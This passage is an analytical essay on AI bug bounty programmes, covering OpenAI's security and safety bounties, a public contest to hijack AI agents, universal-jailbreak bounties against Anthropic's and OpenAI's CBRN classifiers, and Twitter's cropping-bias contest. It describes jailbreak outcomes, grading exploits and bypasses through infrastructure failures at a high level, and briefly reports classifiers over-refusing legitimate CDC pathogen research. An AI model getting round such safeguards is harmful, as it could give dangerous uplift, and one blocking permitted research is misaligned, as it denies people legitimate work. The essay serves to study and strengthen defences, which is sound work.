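In the first 24 hours of OpenAI's security bug bounty programme, hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws, for an average reward of $1,287.50 (Pringle 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*). The total number of flaws found had reached 209 by March 2025 (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*). A year later, Infosecurity Magazine reported a total of 409.

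OpenAI rewarded about nine flaws a month in the first two years and about 17 a month in the third. The pace rose after OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, a change described in ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. The larger reward may have contributed, but so may the new products OpenAI released that year, including agents, which gave researchers more to attack.

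The payments suggest that the higher maximum had little direct effect. Days after the count of 409, Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found 417 rewards on the programme's Bugcrowd page and an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. For that average to include one reward of the maximum $100,000, OpenAI would have had to reward about 255 flaws in those three months, even if every other payment had been $200, the minimum in 2023. It rewarded only about 200 in the whole year. So almost certainly nobody earned the maximum in that period, and most of the flaws were probably minor.

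The programme was also cheap. If the average reward over its whole life was between $590.95 and $1,287.50, OpenAI paid between about $240,000 and $530,000 for 409 flaws. A few large rewards in the months without published averages would raise the total. Still, this is probably less than an experienced security engineer costs a leading AI company over three years. Finifter and colleagues found roughly the same for browsers.

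At $590.95 per rewarded flaw, a researcher would need to find about 102 flaws to earn $60,000 a year, or half of all the flaws OpenAI rewarded in the year to March 2026. Very few people could make a living from this programme alone, so it depends on researchers who have other jobs, look for flaws at many companies or enjoy the work.

The counts come from Bugcrowd, which sells bounty services, and they don't include a list of the flaws, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 409 concerned AI. Given the programme's scope, many were probably conventional faults in websites and accounts. Figures for other companies are no more helpful. Google paid $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to a SecurityWeek headline, with no separate figure for AI.

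### Six rewards for safety

The safety programme has produced much less. Quinn counted two rewards, averaging $500, a few days after the programme launched in March 2026. In June, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six. The average over the previous three months was $250, the lowest amount the programme pays. If the four later rewards all fell within those three months, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total.

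The essay makes this look worse by dating the start of the programme to July 2025, without giving a source. OpenAI opened it to the public in March 2026. The most likely explanation is confusion with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a restricted contest for universal jailbreaks on biological and chemical questions, which opened for applications on 17 July 2025. OpenAI may also have run the safety programme privately before the public launch, which would make both dates correct. Six rewards in the roughly three months after the public launch is about two a month, but counting from July 2025 lowers the rate to about one every two months.

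Even two a month is low for a company with hundreds of millions of users. According to the essay, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but it may also be that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. The published numbers fit all three explanations.

Outsiders can at least see the low pay and strict rules. A researcher may earn only $250 for a hijack that meets the 50% threshold and the programme's other conditions. Someone with the skill to do this could instead look for an account flaw, which has recently paid more on average. If many researchers make that choice, the count will stay low however vulnerable the agents are.

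Some serious reports may be counted in the security programme's total, because OpenAI can move submissions between the two programmes and a hijack that exposes a customer's data may count as a security flaw. Outsiders may therefore have found more safety problems than the six rewarded in the safety programme.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many people took part, how many reports they sent and why it rejected the ones that earned no reward. If 300 skilled people had tried for three months and found only six minor flaws, that would be good evidence that the agents are robust, whereas six rewards from ten reports would mean almost nothing. The essay also calls for examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, but mainly to save researchers time.

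### A public contest to hijack agents

Contests supply some of the missing information because the organisers can record every attempt. Zou and colleagues describe the largest public example, a 2025 competition, in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants tried to make 22 AI agents break the rules of their deployment in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by accessing data without authorisation or taking illicit financial actions. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

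About one attempt in 30 succeeded. That average includes beginners, early experiments and people who repeated a method that already worked, so it doesn't measure a competent attacker's chance of getting through. Zou and colleagues therefore turned the results into a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks that they could run on many models. Most agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not much harder to hijack.

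These results weaken, but don't refute, the idea that OpenAI's safety programme found little because agents are robust. The contest tested models from early 2025, which developers have since replaced, and participants could keep trying without risking a ban. But if a crowd could break every kind of agent in 2025, it is more plausible that low pay and narrow rules kept the 2026 count low than that there was almost nothing left to find.

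The gap between 60,000 contest successes and six bounty rewards greatly overstates the difference in what the two found. A contest may count the same trick many times, against different agents and in different scenarios, whereas a bounty pays for it once. The 60,000 successes could therefore come from a fairly small number of underlying weaknesses. The contest organisers also provided the targets and defined success in advance, so participants did not have to show that anyone had suffered harm or explain how to repair the agent.

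Contests record failed attacks as well as successful ones, so their results can be used to estimate how often attacks succeed and to compare agents. Open bounties have no record of failed attacks, but they run all year on the real product, and some flaws appear only with its real permissions and connections to other services. For example, an agent may behave well in a simulated office and still leak files in a real one because somebody gave it access to the wrong folder.

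Contests also show how much effort an attack takes. Participants in Anthropic's February 2025 challenge to break Claude's safeguards had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours by the time one of them passed all eight levels, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new AI security system falls to hackers within days* (2025).

### Private chats for $5,000

In October 2026 the open programme handled one report well but paid little for it. The security firm Parameter found a flaw that could let an attacker see a ChatGPT user's private conversations and act from the user's account if the user opened a shared link. Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, OpenAI reproduced it and raised its priority on 21 October, and by 26 October the web versions of ChatGPT blocked the attack (Infobae, *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas*, 2026). Parameter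 published its findings two days later. It had tested only on its own accounts and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real users.

OpenAI fixed a serious flaw in eight days and paid a $5,000 bounty for it. The amount was not unusual under the rates then in force. OpenAI's own example of a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account would have earned $6,500, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The software developer Simon Willison thought the $5,000 might be low given how much the flaw could have exposed, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* described OpenAI's rewards in general as rather low compared with those of competitors.

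OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards on 2 November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The $100,000 ceiling for exceptional findings did not change, so the increase in the top payout to $172,000 comes entirely from bonuses.

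The bonuses multiply one another. Punto Informatico gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. OpenAI's top example comes to $171,925, which implies a factor of 1.15 for the highest of five loyalty levels:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

The same factors turn a $30,000 reward into about $51,577, which is OpenAI's new figure for the one-click account takeover. Both are worked examples, not payments anyone has received. A newcomer who sends an excellent report about an older feature would get neither the loyalty bonus nor the new-feature bonus, so they would earn at most $34,500 for an ordinary critical flaw, still more than five times the old $6,500.

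Parameter may also receive more money. OpenAI promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days if they would have been higher under the new ranges. Parameter reported its flaw only 15 days before the announcement, so its $5,000 reward must fall within that period.

The design fits the research on crowds fairly well. A bonus for testing new features gives experienced researchers a reason to return when there are fresh flaws to find, which the work of Maillart and colleagues supports. The loyalty bonus is the exception, because it rewards people for staying in a programme where their chance of another discovery is falling. It may still be worth paying if regulars write better reports, and at 15% it is unlikely to put newcomers off.

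The increase applies to the security programme. If OpenAI keeps the safety programme's maximum at $7,500, researchers who can choose between the two programmes will have even less reason to spend a month on a hijack that may not qualify.

### Software that looks for flaws

OpenAI has also been building tools that do some of the crowd's work. Codex Security is an AI agent that reads a project's code, looks for flaws, tests them in an isolated environment and proposes repairs. In 30 days it scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Codex Security Scanned 1.2 Million Commits and Found 10,561 High-Severity Issues* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that the tool had covered more than 30 million commits by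 June.

These are OpenAI's own figures for its own product, and they count findings, whereas the 409 rewards in three years were for flaws that somebody had checked and paid for. Comparing the two is therefore weak evidence that human researchers have little left to do. The Hacker News gives 13 entries from the public register of vulnerabilities as examples, which show that the tool can find real flaws but not how many of the 11,353 findings are real. OpenAI says that false positives fell by more than half over time, but doesn't give the starting rate. The June figures include more than 500,000 findings that were fixed, but software also decided which ones counted as fixed.

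The tool also works from the source code, which most bounty hunters never see. They attack the finished service from outside, where a flaw may come from a careless setting or another company's software. Such tools should therefore replace bounty hunters first in finding ordinary coding mistakes. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses models to search its own systems for configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections, so AI could replace bounty hunters in finding other kinds of flaws too.

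In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to break into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems and reported the result through Anthropic's bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, human researchers had failed for several days before the agents succeeded in less than 12 hours.

That comparison isn't fair to the humans, because the target changed along with the method. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports, citing an Anthropic representative, that Cathedral spent the first days on Anthropic's own software and then moved on to business tools from other companies. Those tools may have been easier targets. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights (the numbers that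 make up a trained model). It also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

OpenAI hired the same startup. When it announced the higher rewards, it also announced a joint effort in which researchers from both companies will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure. According to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, this builds on an earlier exercise in which OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix security flaws with help from its coding tool Codex. The arrangement with Cathedral is closer to red teaming than to a bounty because OpenAI chooses the testers.

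OpenAI has quadrupled its rewards for outside researchers, which suggests that it doesn't regard its tools as a substitute for them. It is also giving some of them the tools. Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI launched with the security firm Trail of Bits and in collaboration with HackerOne, pays researchers to work with the maintainers of open-source software and gives them Codex Security. People review the models' findings before they add to the maintainers' workload. OpenAI doesn't usually compete for other companies' reward money either. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states that it "generally will not participate in Bug Bounty programs" when it reports flaws in other companies' software, including those its AI finds.

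Independent researchers may still lose income. If a company runs a good scanner before each release, the remaining flaws will be harder to find, and researchers will need higher rewards to justify their time. That could explain the November increase, although OpenAI has not given it as a reason. AI tools also make it easier to submit convincing but wrong reports. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, some of them AI-generated.

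Researchers with the same tools may also become more alike. In the example of the obscure file format, the crowd did well because a few of its 500 members knew something the others didn't. If all 500 run the same model with similar instructions, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and the company will pay whoever reports each flaw first and reject the rest as duplicates. A model trained on the file format would find that flaw without a crowd. To find the flaws the model misses, the company still needs people who search elsewhere, and it has to pay them enough to keep searching.

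## Bounties on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic run private programmes that offer tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak on biological questions. Anthropic started in 2024 and has published fairly detailed results, while OpenAI started in 2025 and has published little beyond its invitations. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, more than one expert doubted that bounties could do much about CBRN risks. These programmes are the best available test of whether those experts are right.

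### How the challenge works

In these bounties, a company writes a fixed list of questions that its model should refuse, and participants look for one method that gets the model to answer all of them. In its 2025 bounty on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user, OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get answers to all ten questions, starting from a new conversation. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find such a prompt and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts.

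Most rounds admit only people the company has vetted. Anthropic selected applicants to its first test for their available time, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment" (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). OpenAI asked applicants to its 2025 rounds for their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's current terms let them say that they take part, but forbid them to reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. This keeps working jailbreaks from spreading, but it stops outsiders from checking the results.

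In Anthropic's published tests, a language model did most of the grading. Anthropic had a version of its model without safeguards answer each question, and used those answers to list the details a useful reply would contain. The grading model then counted how many of these details appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least about half the average of the model without safeguards. On one question in a 2025 challenge, that average was 8.6 points and participants needed five to pass. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements how it grades answers.

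### Why one dangerous answer earns little or nothing

Sharma and colleagues argue that, to build a weapon, a person without training would need a model to give specific help with nearly every question that came up. The answers would also have to be reliable, because a novice can't check them. Only a universal jailbreak could provide all of this. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the protections for the company's more dangerous models, similarly assumes that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

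A simple calculation shows why breadth matters so much. Suppose that a project has ten steps, that each requires detailed help, and that a jailbreak supplies it 60% of the time, independently at each step. The chance of getting help with all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. A jailbreak that worked 95% of the time would supply all ten with a probability of about 60%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, with the 60% taken from their most successful participant, and stress that it is only illustrative.

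The model probably overestimates the protection. An attacker can try again, ask a different company's chatbot or look some steps up in a library. An attacker who is stuck on only one step may need just one good answer. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough, and that it can't say with confidence how likely such cases are.

Single answers are also much easier to get. Researchers at Cisco got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that are not universal. Being so easy to get makes single answers more worrying, but it also strengthens the case against paying for each one.

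### Anthropic's first test

Anthropic announced its first bounty on universal jailbreaks in the summer of 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, and offered up to $15,000. It gave participants access to an unreleased safeguard. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them.

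Over two months these people spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), a figure based partly on participants' own reports of their time. They submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail the unguarded model gave, though nine answered more than six by that standard. No report answered more than five when answers needed about as much detail as the unguarded model's. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all, most of it for partial successes.

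Sharma and colleagues had tuned this prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. They later built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of a large set of automated attacks, but the 183 participants had not attacked that version.

One report at first seemed to contain answers to every question. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. They left the report out of the results because the classifier had worked. This is fair for a test of the classifier, but someone who wanted the information could get it whichever component had failed. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, by contrast, recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate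 vulnerabilities.

### A public challenge with four winners

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which anyone could try to get a demonstration system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The challenge drew 300,000 chats and 3,700 hours of attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares its name with the paper, reports 339 participants. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

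HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four winning teams shared $55,000. One team earned the $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another team's method to be borderline universal, because its author had to adapt it to several questions and supply parts of the last answer. The other two teams needed several methods.

Anthropic's web post describes the 339 people as everyone who attempted the challenge, but the chart in the same post and the later safeguards report both give 339 as the number who got past the first question. The number who tried was therefore probably larger, and the share who succeeded smaller than four in 339.

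According to the safeguards report, the winners each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. A real attacker would face some obstacles that the winners did not. Participants learned at once from the automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while an attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who repeatedly triggered them, although it normally does. But a real attacker has more than a week, and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day.

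### Later rounds and better classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) invited researchers to attack new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before their release, with rewards of up to $25,000. The round ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. The May round shows that a bounty can run before deployment, which answers one objection in the survey of experts, at least for this kind of flaw.

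The programme now runs continuously and pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. People outside the programme can report universal jailbreaks on biological threats through a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

Anthropic did not publish separate results for these rounds. The best account of what participants found is in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares four classifier systems. Each system was tested on eight CBRN questions under similar rules, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of the eight questions in half the detail the unguarded model would give.

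| Classifier system | Queries from participants | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system, with a cheap first check and a more careful second one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
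| Production system, whose first check reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last-generation tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they probably include the May 2025 round. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four methods that got the model to answer every question, and 100 hours on the one that defeated the exchange classifier. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding any such method.

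The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. The two-stage system yielded one high-risk vulnerability per 114,000 queries. If the production system had been equally weak and discoveries came at random, participants would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one such vulnerability in their 198,000 queries. Even at the last-generation system's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The production system may well be the strongest of the four, and it is the cheapest to run, but the bounty alone is weak evidence that it is harder to break than the system before it.

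The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on how "universal" is defined. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that works on a majority of the questions, but in the results they count only methods that work on all eight. By the looser definition, the production system's single high-risk vulnerability would qualify.

The paper also discloses, in a footnote, that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's shorter public summary of the paper mentions neither this nor the four methods that defeated the previous generation. It correctly states that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for the newest system.

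### OpenAI's rounds

OpenAI followed the bounty on ChatGPT agent with the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025); testing began on 16 September. The new round again had ten biological and chemical questions and a first prize of $25,000, but the jailbreak now had to get the answers without triggering OpenAI's moderation system.

In April 2026 OpenAI opened the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), with five questions, all on biology. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. The top reward was still $25,000, but OpenAI had dropped the separate $10,000 prize for using several prompts, leaving only smaller discretionary awards for partial success.

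On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. The higher reward applied to the newer GPT-5.6, and to GPT-5.5 until its testing ended on 27 July. OpenAI accepts applications on a rolling basis and says it will tell participants when the scope changes.

OpenAI appears to have published no results from any of these rounds. The announcements don't give the number of participants, the time they spent, or the name of any winner. The only hint about the results is that OpenAI doubled the GPT-5.5 reward in July. The original prize was for the first universal jailbreak, so OpenAI would have had less reason to double it if someone had already won. But the July announcement no longer limits the reward to the first finder, and OpenAI may have just wanted more people to take part.

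More is publicly known about a different test, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, and OpenAI says it used them to measure and improve those systems. OpenAI set up special configurations to help UK AISI test, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in all. This shows that OpenAI can publish the outcome of a search for jailbreaks without revealing the methods, and it could do the same for the bounties.

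### What it means when nobody succeeds

Anthropic's first test is the clearest example of a null result. Suppose that each of the 183 active participants independently had the same chance, *p*, of finding a universal jailbreak. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁸³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.6%. The result therefore makes success rates above 1.6% implausible, at the usual 95% level, but it is compatible with anything below that. At a rate of 1.6%, the expected number of successes among 339 people is

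0.016 × 339 ≈ 5.4,

or five or six.

In February 2025 four participants or teams got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This should not have been surprising if the earlier result is read this way. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will find none about 58% of the time. So even if the system in the first test had been as weak as the February one, Anthropic would more likely than not have seen nobody find a universal jailbreak.

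This is only an illustration. The two tests used different classifiers, questions and rules, and the two groups were not equally skilled. Anthropic had selected the first group, while the 339 in the second had all passed one question already. The participants' attempts were probably not independent either, since many of them will have started from the same published attacks.

By this arithmetic, a company would need to see about 3,000 participants fail to bring the upper bound down to one in 1,000. Even then, the result would apply only to people like those participants, and a state laboratory or a few determined specialists may be much better at getting around the safeguards.

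The hours each participant spends may matter more than the number of participants. The 183 participants in the 2024 test spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 each, while the quickest winner in February 2025 needed 33 hours. The comparison is rough because the systems differed, but many participants in the first test may have given up before success became likely. Some surely worked much longer than the average, and a company could make its null result easier to interpret by publishing how the hours were distributed.

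The two-stage system is the best evidence that a bounty's null result can mislead. Participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a method that got all eight questions answered, but outside experts then found one.

These results do support the weaker claim that Anthropic mainly makes, that the classifiers make jailbreaking much harder for casual attackers. According to the safeguards report, universal jailbreaks were widely available before Anthropic introduced the classifiers, and almost anyone could use them. Even skilled people now seem to need 30 hours or more to find one. Anthropic expected in the report that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on one day in five to ten, or less often. One day in five to ten is 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic adds that these jailbreaks would probably give worse answers than an unguarded model.

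Even when nobody wins a round, the company can use the attacks it collects to make similar attacks much less likely to work, although jailbreaks have no complete fix. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its 2024 test and split them by date. It had a language model write variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could take days. However, wrongful refusals on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

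### A bypass is not yet a weapon

A bounty directly tests whether somebody can get past the safeguard, but not whether the model's answer is correct or gives real uplift.

The grading only partly measures correctness. Because the list of expected details comes from an unguarded model, an answer that repeats that model's mistakes can earn full marks. Answers can also score well simply by being long. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants in the first test had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

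In the February 2025 scores, passing answers to seven of the eight questions contained on average 59% to 75% of the detail that the unguarded model gave. On the remaining question, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so these averages don't show how much a patient attacker could extract with the same methods.

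Jailbreaks can also make a model worse at science. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard but harmless science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. A novice who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would gain less from a jailbroken model than even the lower scores imply. But the gap between the two attacks is worrying, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

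No bounty measures uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone beyond what they could do with only a library and a search engine. Participants don't carry out the instructions, and nobody compares them with people who lack the model. That requires a controlled study, which companies run separately. Organisers also choose the questions partly for safety. Sharma and colleagues used ten that were not hazardous to share, and the difficulty varied widely. Four reports contained answers to the hardest question at half detail, and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. The questions in an actual project could be easier or harder than any of these.

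The borderline winner of February 2025 is an example of the gap. Someone who has to supply parts of an answer before the model will give the rest has got past the safeguard, but already knows some of the answer.

A public dispute in June 2026 involved the same distinction. A researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model, and that the others contained only general information from public sources and gave no meaningful uplift. That may be right, but Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and outsiders had little evidence to check its answer. Accuracy is somewhat easier for independent experts to assess. Digital Trends reports that specialists in biology and terrorism examined some ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT about poisons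 and biological weapons, and judged some of the information dangerously accurate.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools separately from how many tasks it works on. If the first score is zero, the finding counts as informational, however many tasks the jailbreak works on. A biological version would be useful, but the assessor would need to measure what a novice can already find out, which is much harder than grading an answer against a list.

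### Narrow scope and modest pay

The programmes cover less than their titles suggest, and their subject matter has narrowed over time. Anthropic's first test covered all CBRN weapons, but its standing programme covers biology. OpenAI dropped chemistry in 2026. Its GPT-5.5 round also covered only one desktop product, so failing there didn't show a participant whether the same method would work in ChatGPT.

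Some failures are outside the scope of any jailbreak bounty. Anthropic disclosed in a risk assessment that its biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026). Bounty participants could not have found this gap, because the classifiers were on in the copy of the model they attacked. Anthropic also exempts some vetted users from the classifiers, so someone who stole one of their access keys would not need a jailbreak.

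Developers have good reasons for limiting the subject of a bounty. A short list of questions lets them grade hundreds of attempts in the same way, and they see some of the gravest risks in biology. Some narrowness is also unavoidable because a bounty has to match the scope of the classifiers, and wider classifiers would block more legitimate work. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

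Restricting a round to one product is harder to justify. An attacker will use whichever product is weakest, and OpenAI did not explain why only Codex was eligible. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes rewarding any example of substantial uplift, which would cover the single dangerous answers that these programmes leave out. But the company would then have to assess uplift for every report, and no company has shown in a bounty that it can do this.

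The $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak lies between OpenAI's top base reward for a critical security flaw and its maximum, before bonuses, for an exceptional one. It looks low next to the new maximum of nearly $172,000 for an exceptional flaw, which Ticong (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, but that figure includes bonuses.

To defend its rates, Anthropic calculated in 2025, when its top reward was $26,000, that a skilled person who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. This counts only the hours of people who succeed. Averaged over all participants, the payouts came to about $20 an hour in the 2024 test ($95,000 for about 4,720 hours) and about $15 an hour in the February 2025 challenge ($55,000 for 3,700 hours). If a participant's chance of success were 1.6%, the upper bound from the 2024 test, a $35,000 reward would be worth about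 $570 on average, or $11 an hour for 50 hours' work. Partial rewards would raise this somewhat.

For the last two systems in the classifier comparison, however, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal methods, cut them for methods that answered fewer questions, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. These changes give participants more reason to hold back a report until their attack is stronger. The test becomes more realistic, but the company may hear about a promising method later.

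In the safeguards report, Anthropic says it will watch for universal jailbreaks selling on black markets for more than it pays, and will consider raising its rewards if that happens or if too few people take part. Both are worth watching, but Anthropic could not tell from them that the most capable people had stayed away. The experts who defeated the two-stage system worked outside the bounty, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An uncertain $35,000 may not be worth several weeks of work to people like them.

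## Bias and other harms on which people disagree

The experts surveyed in 2024 praised bounties for finding bias but doubted that they work on value-laden issues. The praise and the doubt concern different jobs, finding harms and judging them. A crowd should be good at finding harms that the developer's staff would have missed, since people tend to notice what a system does to people like themselves. It has no such advantage in deciding whether something is a harm, how serious it is and what fix would be right. Those decisions are usually quick for a leaked invoice but can take up most of the work for a biased answer.

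### Twitter's cropping contest

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, noticed that Twitter's automatic cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. The algorithm predicted where a viewer would look first and cropped the picture around that point. Twitter's researchers investigated for four months and found that the algorithm tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). Kyra Yee, one of the researchers, thought their study was too narrow, partly because it had reduced race to Black and white.

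Twitter (2021) then asked outsiders to find other problems with the model. It shared the model and its code, and anyone with a HackerOne account could enter from 30 July to 6 August 2021. It offered five prizes of $500 to $3,500, totalling $7,000. The points available depended on the type of harm. Entrants could earn more by explaining how a bias would hurt a community, by covering more than one marginalised group, or by showing that it affected many people.

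Twitter received more than 30 entries. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize by altering faces and showing that the algorithm favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and stereotypically feminine versions. The second-placed entry showed that the algorithm rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and the third showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Another winner found that it favoured emojis with lighter skin. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* also mentions entries about veterans and religious groups, whom the company's own study had not covered.

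Twitter's bounty succeeded at finding biases. A member of the company's ethics team said that finding them all would have taken the team a year. Kayser-Bril points out in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the prizes cost about two weeks of a software engineer's wages. He contrasts the average prize of $1,400 with an average of over $10,000 for security flaws, but OpenAI's first security rewards averaged only $1,287.50, so the winners were not unusually badly paid. The other 25 or so entrants won nothing, though some of them may have found a real bias, whereas a security bounty would have paid for every valid and new report.

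Judging went less smoothly. Twitter's team had less than 48 hours to read and grade the entries. The four judges disagreed with one another, and some staff liked entries that had scored too low to win, so the team improvised a category of honourable mentions. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, praised much of the scoring but objected to the points for the number of people affected, which gave researchers a reason to ignore small groups, such as trans people, who sometimes suffer the worst harm. To score the entries, Twitter had to decide whether a mild harm to millions is worse than a severe one to a few thousand, which is a moral question.

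It is hard to credit the contest with any fix, because Twitter had begun to show ordinary photos uncropped in May, before the contest opened. After the contest, Twitter said it would keep reducing its use of the cropping algorithm and would apply the contest's scoring rules in its own risk assessments. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, hoped to turn the contest into a standing programme. Meanwhile, Twitter's security bounty programme closed any report of bias as "Not Applicable".

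Kulynych told The Next Web (2021) that bounties are limited because harms from algorithms often come from design rather than mistakes. If an algorithm spreads clickbait because the company built it to maximise engagement, the company may not want to fix it.

### The Queer in AI workshop

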